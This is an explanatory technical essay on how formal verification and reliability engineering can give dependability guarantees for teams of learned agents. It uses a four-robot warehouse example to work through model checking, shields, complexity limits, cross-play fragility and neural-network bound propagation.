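# Dependability guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning from formal methods and reliability engineering

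## What does it mean for a team of learned agents to be dependable?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a vehicle or a program that routes network traffic. In cooperative MARL, the agents pursue one goal, which their designers express as a reward, a number the environment returns after each step. Training adjusts the agents until the reward they collect is high on average.

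High average performance is a weak reason to trust a team of learned agents near people or expensive goods, because it does not show how often or how badly the team fails. Two older disciplines address these questions. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that every behaviour of a model meets a stated requirement. Reliability engineering estimates how often a system fails in service, mostly from tests and records of use. Engineers developed both for systems whose behaviour somebody had designed. A learned team's behaviour emerges from training instead, which makes both difficult to apply.

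### How a team learns

A single learning agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry:

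Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In either version, the designers have to express everything they care about through the reward r, so a collision counts only as much as the penalty r assigns to it.

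The basic model for several agents is the Markov game. All agents act at each step, and their joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s determines the probability T(s, **a**, s′) of each next state s′. Each agent's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing during training.

Real agents rarely see the whole state. The usual model of the cooperative case, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines in full, is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds two things to the transition probabilities: a single reward R(s, **a**) that the whole team shares, and for each agent a set of observations with their probabilities. Agent i cannot base its choice on s. It has only its own history hᵢ of past actions and observations, and so the joint policy, the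 policies of all agents taken together, splits into a product:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The product form means that no agent can consult another when choosing an action, unless the model includes communication as an action. Any coordination must already be built into the individual policies. The product form also makes the problem very hard. Finding the best policy for a fully observed single-agent problem takes time polynomial in its size, whereas Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. Practitioners therefore aim for a good joint policy rather than a provably best one.

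Most multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms use centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history. One alternative is to keep central control throughout, but this requires fast, reliable communication and scales badly with the number of agents. Another is to let every agent learn alone from the start.

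### A warehouse with four robots

A small warehouse serves as an example. It is based on the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), a simulator that *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes. Robots on a grid fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and then return them. A robot can move forward, turn either way, and load or unload a shelf. It observes a 3×3 block of cells around itself, and reward comes only with a completed delivery. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) ran the simulator on floors of 10×11 and 10×20 cells with two and four robots. The example uses the larger floor, four robots and a shift of 500 steps.

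The narrow view creates a hazard. Suppose two robots face each other along an aisle with one empty cell between them. Each observes only the cells next to its own, so neither detects the other, and both may drive into the empty cell at the same step. They can't rule this out from their current observations, but a convention such as one-way aisles would prevent it. The robots may learn such a convention in centralised training and then follow it without communicating. But a learned convention is encoded only in the weights of neural networks, so it may hold in nearly every situation and fail in a few.

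In the simulator, such a lapse does little harm because the simulator cancels the move. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses the number of cancelled movements to measure interference between RWARE robots. On a real warehouse floor, the same move could cause a collision.

Suppose an operator has trained two joint policies for the fleet and tries each for 1,000 shifts. The numbers are invented, and no shift has more than one collision.

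| | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per shift | 50 | 52 |
| Shifts with a collision, out of 1,000 | 5 | 40 |
| Average reward if a collision costs 1 | 49.995 | 51.96 |
| Average reward if a collision costs 100 | 49.5 | 48.0 |

With one point per delivery and one point off per collision, the fast policy scores almost two points more per shift than the slow one, even though it collides eight times as often. The penalty of one has a precedent in the 2025 benchmarking study, which deducts the same amount per collision in a different task where agents have to spread out over landmarks. The ranking flips once the penalty exceeds about 57 points, but extra deliveries can still make up for collisions. With a penalty of 100, a third policy with 54 deliveries and the same 40 collisions would average 50.0 and again outscore the slow one.

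Heavy penalties can also make an agent too cautious to complete its task. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) trained a single wheeled robot with a high penalty for crashes. Early in training, the robot moved so carefully that it stayed safe but never reached its goal.

Cardei and colleagues provide real results to compare with the table. They tested several MARL methods in their own task-allocation environment, where if several agents pick the same task, all but the closest lose a turn. Policies with nearly identical return, the total reward over a run, differed substantially in how they coordinated. Adding an explicit penalty for picking the same task changed the agents' behaviour but left the task return almost unchanged. A lost turn is much less serious than a crash, so this is evidence about coordination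 and only indirectly about safety. It shows that policies with similar returns can behave differently. Cardei and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which return, reward and win rate dominate the published metrics, and many environments are judged by a single type of metric.

### Dependability, and how it fails

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary and defines dependability in two ways. The first definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasizes justification. The second is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which provides a test. Under the second definition, a dependable fleet may fail occasionally, provided that someone has set the acceptable limits in advance.

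Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, which means the fleet can take an order when one arrives. Reliability is continuity of correct service, for example through a whole shift. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. These attributes can conflict. For example, keeping all four robots parked in their charging bays makes the fleet very safe but unavailable.

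Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to failure. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. In the warehouse, the fault might be a flaw in one robot's policy that makes it break the one-way convention after a rare sequence of turns. The fault lies dormant until an order produces that sequence. Then the robot selects a wrong move, which is the error. The error causes no failure if the aisle is empty, but if another robot is there, the two collide and the fleet fails.

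The chain can run through several agents. When one component's service fails, the failure becomes an external fault for the components that rely on that service. A robot that stalls in an aisle has itself failed, and it is now an obstacle that the three others may never have met in training. It is harder than it looks to say which of these events should count as a failure of the team. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Reliable Multiagent Systems* (2019) summarises a seminar where one working group listed the meaning of "collectively reliable" first among its open issues, followed by the relation between the reliability of single agents, their coordination mechanisms and the whole.

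Under the taxonomy, a service can fail because it violates its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In MARL, the reward largely serves as the specification. If it counts deliveries but not collisions, a fleet that collides may be doing exactly what its training favoured.

### Two ways to justify trust

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways to make a system dependable into preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults. Formal verification mainly helps remove faults, and failure statistics help forecast them.

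Model checking is the formal technique that matters most for MARL. An engineer writes a model of the system and a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour, and an algorithm decides whether the model meets it. Jansen (2023), in *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calls this rigour a natural fit for AI systems but lists three obstacles for reinforcement learning: scaling to problems with many dimensions, giving guarantees in continuous spaces, and handling uncertainty. Deep learning adds a more basic obstacle. As *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, its algorithms typically output only a policy and an estimate of its value, which leaves the resulting behaviour opaque to analysis. Multiple agents add a further difficulty because each one multiplies the number of joint states.

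A reliability engineer can estimate a system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a single task, without modeling its internals. The engineer draws tasks from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations that arise in use, and counts the failures.

### One requirement, written three ways

For example, the fleet may be required to finish its shift without a collision. The proposition *collision* is true when two robots have entered the same cell or tried to swap cells, and *end* is true after step 500.

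Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. It has operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), and the requirement becomes

¬collision U end

The formula means that no collision occurs until the shift ends. A model satisfies an LTL formula only if every one of its runs does, however improbable. If even one sequence of orders and moves in the model ends in a crash, the model fails the formula, whether the policy is slow or fast.

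Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a bound on the probability instead. Let the operator tolerate a collision in one shift out of a hundred, a lenient figure that keeps the arithmetic easy:

P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U end ]

To evaluate the formula, a model checker needs a model with probabilities. The simplest kind is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them at each step. A very crude DTMC for the slow policy has the states *apart*, *close* and *collision*. From *apart*, the fleet becomes *close* with probability 0.1 per step. From *close*, it returns to *apart* with probability 0.8, collides with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays *close*. A fleet that starts *apart* then spends about 55 of its 500 steps *close*, and the probability of a shift without a collision is about 0.9945, so the requirement holds. If the collision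 probability is 0.0002 instead, the result drops to about 0.989 and the requirement fails. The calculation is exact in both cases, but whether the requirement holds depends on a collision probability that somebody had to estimate.

The reliability engineer writes the requirement as a limit on the probability of failure on demand, with one shift as the demand:

pfd = Σₓ profile(x) × Pr(collision | x) ≤ 0.01

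The sum runs over the kinds of shift x that occur in use. Suppose 95% of shifts are ordinary, with a collision probability of 0.003, and 5% fall in the holiday rush, with a probability of 0.043. The total is 0.005, which matches the slow policy's record of 5 in 1,000. This is within the limit, although after only 1,000 shifts the true probability could still be above it. If rush shifts grow to 30% of the total, the collision probability rises to 0.015 and exceeds the limit, even with the same robots and policies.

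If the Markov chain were a perfect copy of the fleet and its orders, the probability of failure on demand would be one minus the probability in the PCTL formula. The two disciplines get this probability from different sources. A model checker covers every run of the model, including runs that no test would ever reach, but its result applies to the warehouse only as far as the model resembles it. Test shifts use the real robots, but their results apply only to shifts similar to those tested.

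None of the three formulas requires a delivery, so the parked fleet satisfies them all. A usable specification would add something like G(request → F delivered), meaning that every request eventually leads to a delivery.

### An agenda for joining the two

*Dependable learning-enabled multiagent systems* (Huang, Peng and Zhao, 2022) describes research at the University of Liverpool whose "ultimate objective" is to combine formal methods, machine learning and reliability engineering for teams of agents. Where the agents and their environment can be modelled explicitly, the researchers develop formal verification in logics that can express what agents know and which strategies they have. Where no such model exists, they use multi-agent deep reinforcement learning, aiming for "efficient and scalable learning methods". They also work on verifying neural networks used for perception, and on explainable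 AI, reliability assessment and safety arguments for learned components.

Verification and multi-agent learning had each produced results separately. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik formulated an automated framework for reasoning about how far one agent trusts another to complete a task. It applies to agents whose behaviour has already been modelled as a stochastic game. Bei Peng had co-written *Weighted QMIX* (2020), which Amato places among the methods of centralised training for decentralised execution. Methods in this family build the team's value from one value per agent, so that each agent can later choose its own action. They aim for higher return and provide no bound on failures.

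Reliability research came closest to combining the two fields, but for single components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), by Zhao, Huang and others, presents a reliability model for image classifiers and similar networks. The model combines an operational profile with evidence from robustness verification. It is part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

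In the same year, Dong and colleagues assessed a learned robot instead of a classifier. They sampled runs of the trained robot and sorted each moment into a risk level by the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, from negligible risk at more than three metres to a crash. They counted the moves between levels to estimate the probabilities of a Markov chain, a more careful version of the three-state chain above. They then used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the robot completes its mission without crashing, along with measures such as resilience (how little the robot strays from a negligible-risk route) and detection (how soon a disturbance drives it into a critical situation). Training stabilised resilience and detection but did not improve them, which Dong and colleagues attributed to a training objective with no term for either.

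Their estimates settled after about 300 sampled runs, and they relied on that convergence instead of calculating confidence intervals. That is a small sample for rare failures. Three hundred shifts of the invented fleet would contain about 17,000 *close* steps and, at one collision per 10,000 such steps, one or two collisions. That is too few to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000, and the PCTL verdict depended on that difference.

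A year later Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, used verification tools to gather safety evidence about individual trajectories and weighted that evidence by how often each task occurs. This combined proof and operational profile in a single reliability figure, again for one robot. The group had now verified teams whose behaviour was not learned and assessed individual learned systems, but was still aiming for a method that would cover a learned team such as the warehouse fleet.

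Others later saw the same gap. In lecture slides, Lindemann (2025) described single-agent learning-enabled systems as fairly well understood, but the design of safe multi-agent ones as unclear. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents the close coupling of learning and verification as a vision, though parts of it already work. Some of the Liverpool researchers have meanwhile moved to teams built from language models. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) name risks of such teams that include agreement without guarantees and uncertainty that cascades from agent to agent.

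## Why do guarantees about single agents not add up to a guarantee about the team?

An engineer who wants to prove that the robots in a fleet do not collide can analyse them all together or analyse each one separately and combine the results. Analysing them together soon takes too much computation as the fleet grows. Analysing them separately takes little computation, but whether a move causes a collision depends on what the other robots do at the same moment.

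### Counting joint states

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies up to seven drones on a 20×20 grid. One drone has 400 possible positions, so seven drones have 400⁷, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, joint positions. A program that examined a billion of these per second would need about 52 years to examine them all. Each drone in the model has about 94 million possible states when velocities, messages and other variables are included along with position.

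The four warehouse robots are a smaller case. Each robot can be in any of 200 cells with any of four headings, so it has 800 states, and the fleet has about 4 × 10¹¹. A fifth robot would multiply that by 800.

These products overstate the work, because a model checker builds only the states the system can reach from its starting positions. For a pair of drones, PRISM kept about 160,000 of 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Even so, Farooq and Iqbal report checking the whole team directly only for three drones, and otherwise rely on analyzing pairs. Checking seven drones one at a time would involve only 7 × 400 = 2,800 positions, which is why separate checks are appealing.

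### An action that is safe only if the other agent waits

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of what separate checks miss. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The two warehouse robots facing each other across one empty cell fit this pattern if 0 means waiting and 1 means driving into the cell. Suppose robot 1 has the more urgent order, so the team's reward is highest when robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits.

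| | Robot 2 waits (0) | Robot 2 enters (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits (0) | safe | safe |
| Robot 1 enters (1) | safe, highest reward | collision |

Whether robot 1 can enter safely depends on what robot 2 does. An engineer could permit each robot only the actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Then neither robot may enter, which leaves only (0,0). This prevents collisions, but neither robot gets through, and it rules out (1,0), the team's best safe choice. If the engineer instead permits every action that is safe against at least one action of the other robot, both robots may enter and can collide.

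Adalat and colleagues define a local action rectangle as the set of joint actions that are possible when each agent has its own list of permitted actions. Separate permissions are jointly safe only if every combination in the rectangle is safe. The three safe cells in the table form an L, so any rectangle that covers all three also covers the collision. The largest safe rectangles are the top row, where robot 1 always waits, and the left column, where robot 2 always waits. Only the left column contains the best choice. To use it, the designers have to commit robot 2 to waiting and let robot 1 rely on that commitment. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues recover the lost action in this way.

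The cautious rule forbids more safe joint actions as the number of agents grows. If four robots surround one free cell and each can enter or wait, they have 16 joint actions. Five of these are safe because at most one robot enters, but the rule allows only the one in which all four wait.

The problem also appears in larger environments. Adalat and colleagues tested shields, which are components that block or replace actions that could violate a safety specification. In three of their six environments, including the RWARE warehouse simulator, they could not build a workable shield for their chosen specifications by giving each agent its own set of actions that are safe whatever its teammates do. A different specification might have allowed one, so the result doesn't show that such shields are impossible for warehouses in general.

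### Checking the agents one at a time

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), proposes a formal definition of a violation by a cooperative team. Each agent i has a policy fᵢ, a neural network with a hidden state hᵢ that stores a summary of its past. The agent observes oᵢ, and 𝒴 is a set of unsafe outputs. The team violates the requirement if and only if

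there is an agent i with a feasible hidden state hᵢ such that fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ∈ 𝒴

A hidden state is feasible if some real history of interaction leads to it. The safety definition applies to one agent's output at a time. In the two-robot example, (1,0) is safe, so robot 1's entering and robot 2's waiting must both stay out of the set of unsafe outputs, 𝒴. Because (0,1) is also safe, robot 1's waiting and robot 2's entering must stay out too. This leaves 𝒴 empty, so two robots that both drive into the cell count as safe. Giving each robot its own set of unsafe outputs does not help, because both sets would be empty for the same reason. If the engineer instead declares entering unsafe, the definition rules out the collision but also the harmless (1,0).

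Marzari and colleagues write that agents can be verified independently "without added conservatism", with the worst agent determining the safety of the system. This holds for requirements that concern one agent at a time, such as staying on the warehouse floor. For collisions, independent checks are sound only if every combination of the agents' individually permitted outputs is safe, and even then they may reject safe behaviour. The survey lists among its open questions when agent-wise verification is "sufficient to guarantee team-level safety".

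It also raises the question of how verification should treat coordination that agents encode in their hidden states. Suppose two robots have learned to take turns, with robot 1 entering only at even steps and robot 2 only at odd ones. Each has a feasible hidden state in which it enters. A verifier that examines the robots separately cannot establish that these two states never occur at the same step, so it cannot rule out a collision, even though the robots always avoid one.

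### What partial observation costs

The robots in the table know that they face each other, but under partial observation they may not. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for one agent that sees the whole state, PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observations and, as Amato also reports, NEXP-complete for two or more such agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for teams, even if P equals NP, because P and NEXP provably differ.

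Planning for a team is difficult partly because there are so many possible policies. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 2,046 different histories over ten steps, and its policy must choose an action for each. If there are two actions to choose from, that allows 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶, and a pair of agents has the square of that number. A planner also can't choose the best action for each history separately, because it depends on what the teammate would do after every history it might have had in the meantime.

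The hardness proof turns this dependence into a game about tiles. The environment picks two squares of a large board at random and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling, for example because the agents saw the same square but named different tiles, or because the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match. Apart from one fixed corner tile, no agent's answer is right or wrong by itself. The agents are certain to lose nothing only if both policies contain the same valid tiling of the entire board. A short description can define an exponentially large board, and deciding whether it has a valid tiling is NEXP-complete.

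Formal methods have a similar result about synthesis, the construction of programs from a specification. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) posed the problem of giving each of several connected processors its own finite-state program so that the programs jointly satisfy a temporal-logic specification whatever inputs arrive. For specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), the problem is undecidable even for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every specification. According to *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017), Finkbeiner and Schewe later traced the difficulty to the information fork, in which two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot see, as two robots with separate views and no radio do.

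Letting agents communicate by radio doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers two processes that exchange messages in rounds. In any round one message may get lost, but never both. Synthesis stays undecidable even if every message carries the sender's complete history, because a sender may not know whether its latest message arrived. Bollig and colleagues proved that, for communication patterns that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded number of rounds. A fleet's designers therefore benefit more from a radio protocol that guarantees timely agreement than from one that only carries a lot of information.

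### What the worst-case results leave open

These theorems rule out a general tool that finds a suitable joint policy for every team and specification efficiently, or at all. They concern the search for a policy, but a trained team already has one. If its policies use finite memory and the environment has a finite model, together they form a Markov chain, which a model checker can evaluate in time polynomial in the number of joint states. The remaining obstacles are that this number can be very large and that analysing even one neural network is NP-hard.

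Practical problems may also be easier than the worst case:

- **Limited time.** A shift of 500 steps with finitely many observations and actions allows only finitely many joint policies. The search is then decidable in principle, though still far too large to carry out exhaustively.
- **Near-optimal solutions.** Finding the best joint policy for an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a method that comes within any chosen ε of the optimum in finite time and memory.
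- **Independent agents.** *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' movements and observations do not affect one another and their combined observations reveal the state. Robots that can block each other's way do not qualify.
- **Small programs.** Bounded synthesis looks for implementations of limited size. It can find one that exists, but if none exists, the engineer can raise the limit forever without learning so.

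*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) presents a planner that gives up optimality to handle longer horizons. A companion algorithm computes an upper bound on the best possible value by periodically revealing the true state. The gap between this bound and the value of the planner's policy limits how much reward the policy can lose relative to the best possible one, but it does not limit how often robots collide.

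Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured the effect of a restricted view in one small case. They placed three agents on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells. The agents moved at random, and each had a local shield that used only what its agent could see. Without shields, 96.9% of runs ended in a collision. With them, none did, but a shield sometimes found no action that was guaranteed to be safe. This happened in 2.2% of runs when the agents saw two cells in every direction and in 41.4% when they saw only one. The smaller view also reduced the share of runs in which all agents reached their targets from 53.3% to 25.6%. A more conservative shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the agents where they were, and under 1% of runs succeeded. The success rates matter less here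 than the effect of the smaller view, because a trained team would choose better moves than a random one.

### When a teammate changes

Even a correct guarantee about one agent can expire without any change to that agent. From robot 1's point of view, robot 2 is part of the environment. If robot 2 chooses its action from the current state, then robot 1 faces the transition probabilities

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′)

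where the sum runs over robot 2's actions a₂. Retraining robot 2 changes π₂ and with it P₁. Suppose robot 1 always enters the contested cell and robot 2 always waits. An analysis of robot 1 correctly gives a collision probability of zero. If retraining makes robot 2 enter in 2% of encounters, the probability per encounter rises to 2%, although robot 1's network is exactly the one the engineer verified. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the same effect on reward: an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay fixed.

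Retraining can also replace one good convention with another. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of cars that all drive on the right and so avoid collisions without knowing each other's destinations. Driving on the left works equally well, as long as every car does it. Similarly, if robot 2 yields in one trained fleet and robot 1 yields in another, both fleets are safe. But if a new fleet combines robot 1 from the first with robot 2 from the second, neither robot yields.

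Researchers test for such mismatches with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play, in which they learn only with their own team, scored 172 on one layout with their original partners and 36 with partners from another run. On a second layout, the score fell from 145 to −81. The runs used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds.

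Some methods produce less fragile teams. Chirra and colleagues also had language models write policies as program code. The policies by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own partners and 191 with others on the first layout, and 161 and 155 on the second. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five independently trained sets of driving agents did about as well with each other as with themselves, perhaps because driving leaves less room for arbitrary conventions than the kitchen tasks do. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested Other-Play, a training method designed to discourage such conventions, and found that changing implementation details as well as the seed made no meaningful difference. All these tests measure average performance, so a new partner could cause a rare collision even if it doesn't lower the average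 score.

A single agent with a library of learned policies can combine them for a new objective by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest stored value. The combined policy is never worse than any policy in the library. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) proves that this guarantee no longer holds when every member of a team applies the rule separately. For any team of two or more agents, the paper constructs a task in which the result is worse than every policy in the library, even though each agent's reward depends only on its own action. The guarantee fails because the stored values are out of date, since each was measured while the teammates followed their old policies.

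In the warehouse, the library might hold one policy for clockwise traffic and one for anticlockwise traffic. If robot 1 chooses clockwise because it is better for its own orders, and robot 2 chooses anticlockwise for the same reason, they meet head-on. The guarantee holds again if the whole team switches together to one jointly trained policy, but this leaves less freedom to give the agents different objectives. Zhao and Li use "safe" to mean no worse in value, so even the restored guarantee does not rule out collisions.

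A guarantee can still hold after a change of teammates if it covers a range of possible teammates. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for selecting a policy with statistical guarantees against predefined undesirable behaviour when an agent works with new partners. The method needs existing data, a set of candidate policies and a specification of the policies that the partners may follow. An engineer who retrains robot 2 would have to show that its new policy still falls within that specification.

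## What can be proved about the trained neural networks themselves?

After training, the weights of the agents' networks are fixed, so the joint policy is a fixed function. An engineer can try to prove statements about this function directly, without replacing it with something simpler such as a decision tree. Tools for checking a single decision are fairly mature, but a shift without collisions depends on 500 decisions by each of four robots, and it is much harder to prove statements about such long sequences.

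### Bounding a single decision

Marzari and colleagues describe the one-step problem with three items: the trained network f, a set 𝒳 of inputs and a set 𝒴 of unsafe outputs. The question is whether any input in 𝒳 produces an output in 𝒴. Suppose another robot has stalled in the cell ahead, so that driving forward always causes a collision. Because of sensor noise, the reading x could be anything from 0 to 1. A tiny network turns the reading into a decision:

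h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.8

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output y is the score for driving minus the score for waiting. The robot drives if y is above zero, and the positive values of y form the unsafe set.

Interval bound propagation passes the range of readings through the network one layer at a time. If x lies in [0, 1], so does h₁. The expression 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU cuts this to [0, 1] for h₂. The upper bound on y combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The lower bound is 0 − 1 − 0.8 = −1.8.

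The resulting interval contains every output the network can produce, but it may contain others too. Changing the constant in the last line produces each possible verdict:

| Constant | Bound on y | True range of y | Verdict from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 | −1.2 to −0.7 | safe: the bound misses the unsafe set |
| −0.8 | −1.8 to 0.2 | −0.8 to −0.3 | undecided |
| −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.1 | undecided |
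| +1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.7 | unsafe: the bound lies wholly inside the unsafe set |

Of the two undecided networks, the one with −0.8 always makes the robot wait, but the one with −0.4 drives it into the stalled robot when the reading is 0.5. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as a bound that lies wholly inside the unsafe set. An engineer who took the absence of such a violation as proof of safety would approve the −0.4 network.

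The bounds are loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Branch-and-bound methods reduce this error by splitting the input range. For the −0.8 network, readings from 0 to 0.5 give a y of at most −0.3. The upper half is still undecided, but splitting it at 0.75 gives a y of at most −0.05 for the lower part and at most −0.3 for the rest. The three pieces cover every reading, so the network is safe.

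Two splits are enough here, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network becomes linear and easy to check, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Guy Katz and others showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A solver can quickly check whether a given combination allows a violation, but no known algorithm finds such a combination quickly in every case. Exact verifiers often express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a 0-1 variable for each ReLU, and rely on the solver to discard most combinations early.

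The same technique can handle two robots that move at once if the engineer places their networks side by side and treats them as one. The unsafe set then contains only outputs in which both robots enter the cell, whereas separate checks had to either forbid entry altogether or miss the collision. The combined network has twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of possible on/off combinations.

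### What an exact answer costs

For debugging, engineers often want to know where a policy fails as well as whether it does. Finding the complete set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for this task on several single-agent policies. Their results for VCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Dubin's rejoin, another control task, show the trade-off:

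| Method | VCAS: unsafe region found | VCAS: time | Dubin's rejoin: unsafe region found | Dubin's rejoin: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | not reported | not reported |
| PREMAP (bounds) | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times as fast as the exact method, with an approximation error of 0.06%, but it missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. Its output is useful for choosing situations to retrain the policy on, but it can't show that the remaining situations are safe.

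The benchmark covers fully connected ReLU networks and single decisions under sensor noise. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for verification over many steps, partly because one would also have to specify a model of the environment and its uncertainty.

### Following the loop

A robot's action changes what it observes next, so closed-loop reachability analyzes the policy together with a model of the environment. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the actions the policy can choose there, and uses the model to bound the states that can follow. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets contains a collision, no run of the model from the starting set collides within the number of steps calculated.

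The difficulty is that every step starts from the previous bound, including states in it that can't really occur. Suppose a robot starts between 2 and 4 metres from a wall and at each step drives half the remaining distance. It never reaches the wall. Interval bounds, however, treat the distance and the length of the next move as independent:

| Step | True distance in metres | Interval bound in metres |
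|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −3 to 3.75 |

After one step, the bound already includes positions where the robot touches the wall. The true range halves at every step, while the bound grows by 50%. Tracking how the move depends on the distance would remove the error in this example, because the dependence is linear. A ReLU network makes the dependence piecewise linear with many pieces, so even methods based on linear approximation lose precision. Marzari and colleagues report that such methods become more conservative as the time horizon grows, and that the splitting needed to counter this limits the size of problem they can handle.

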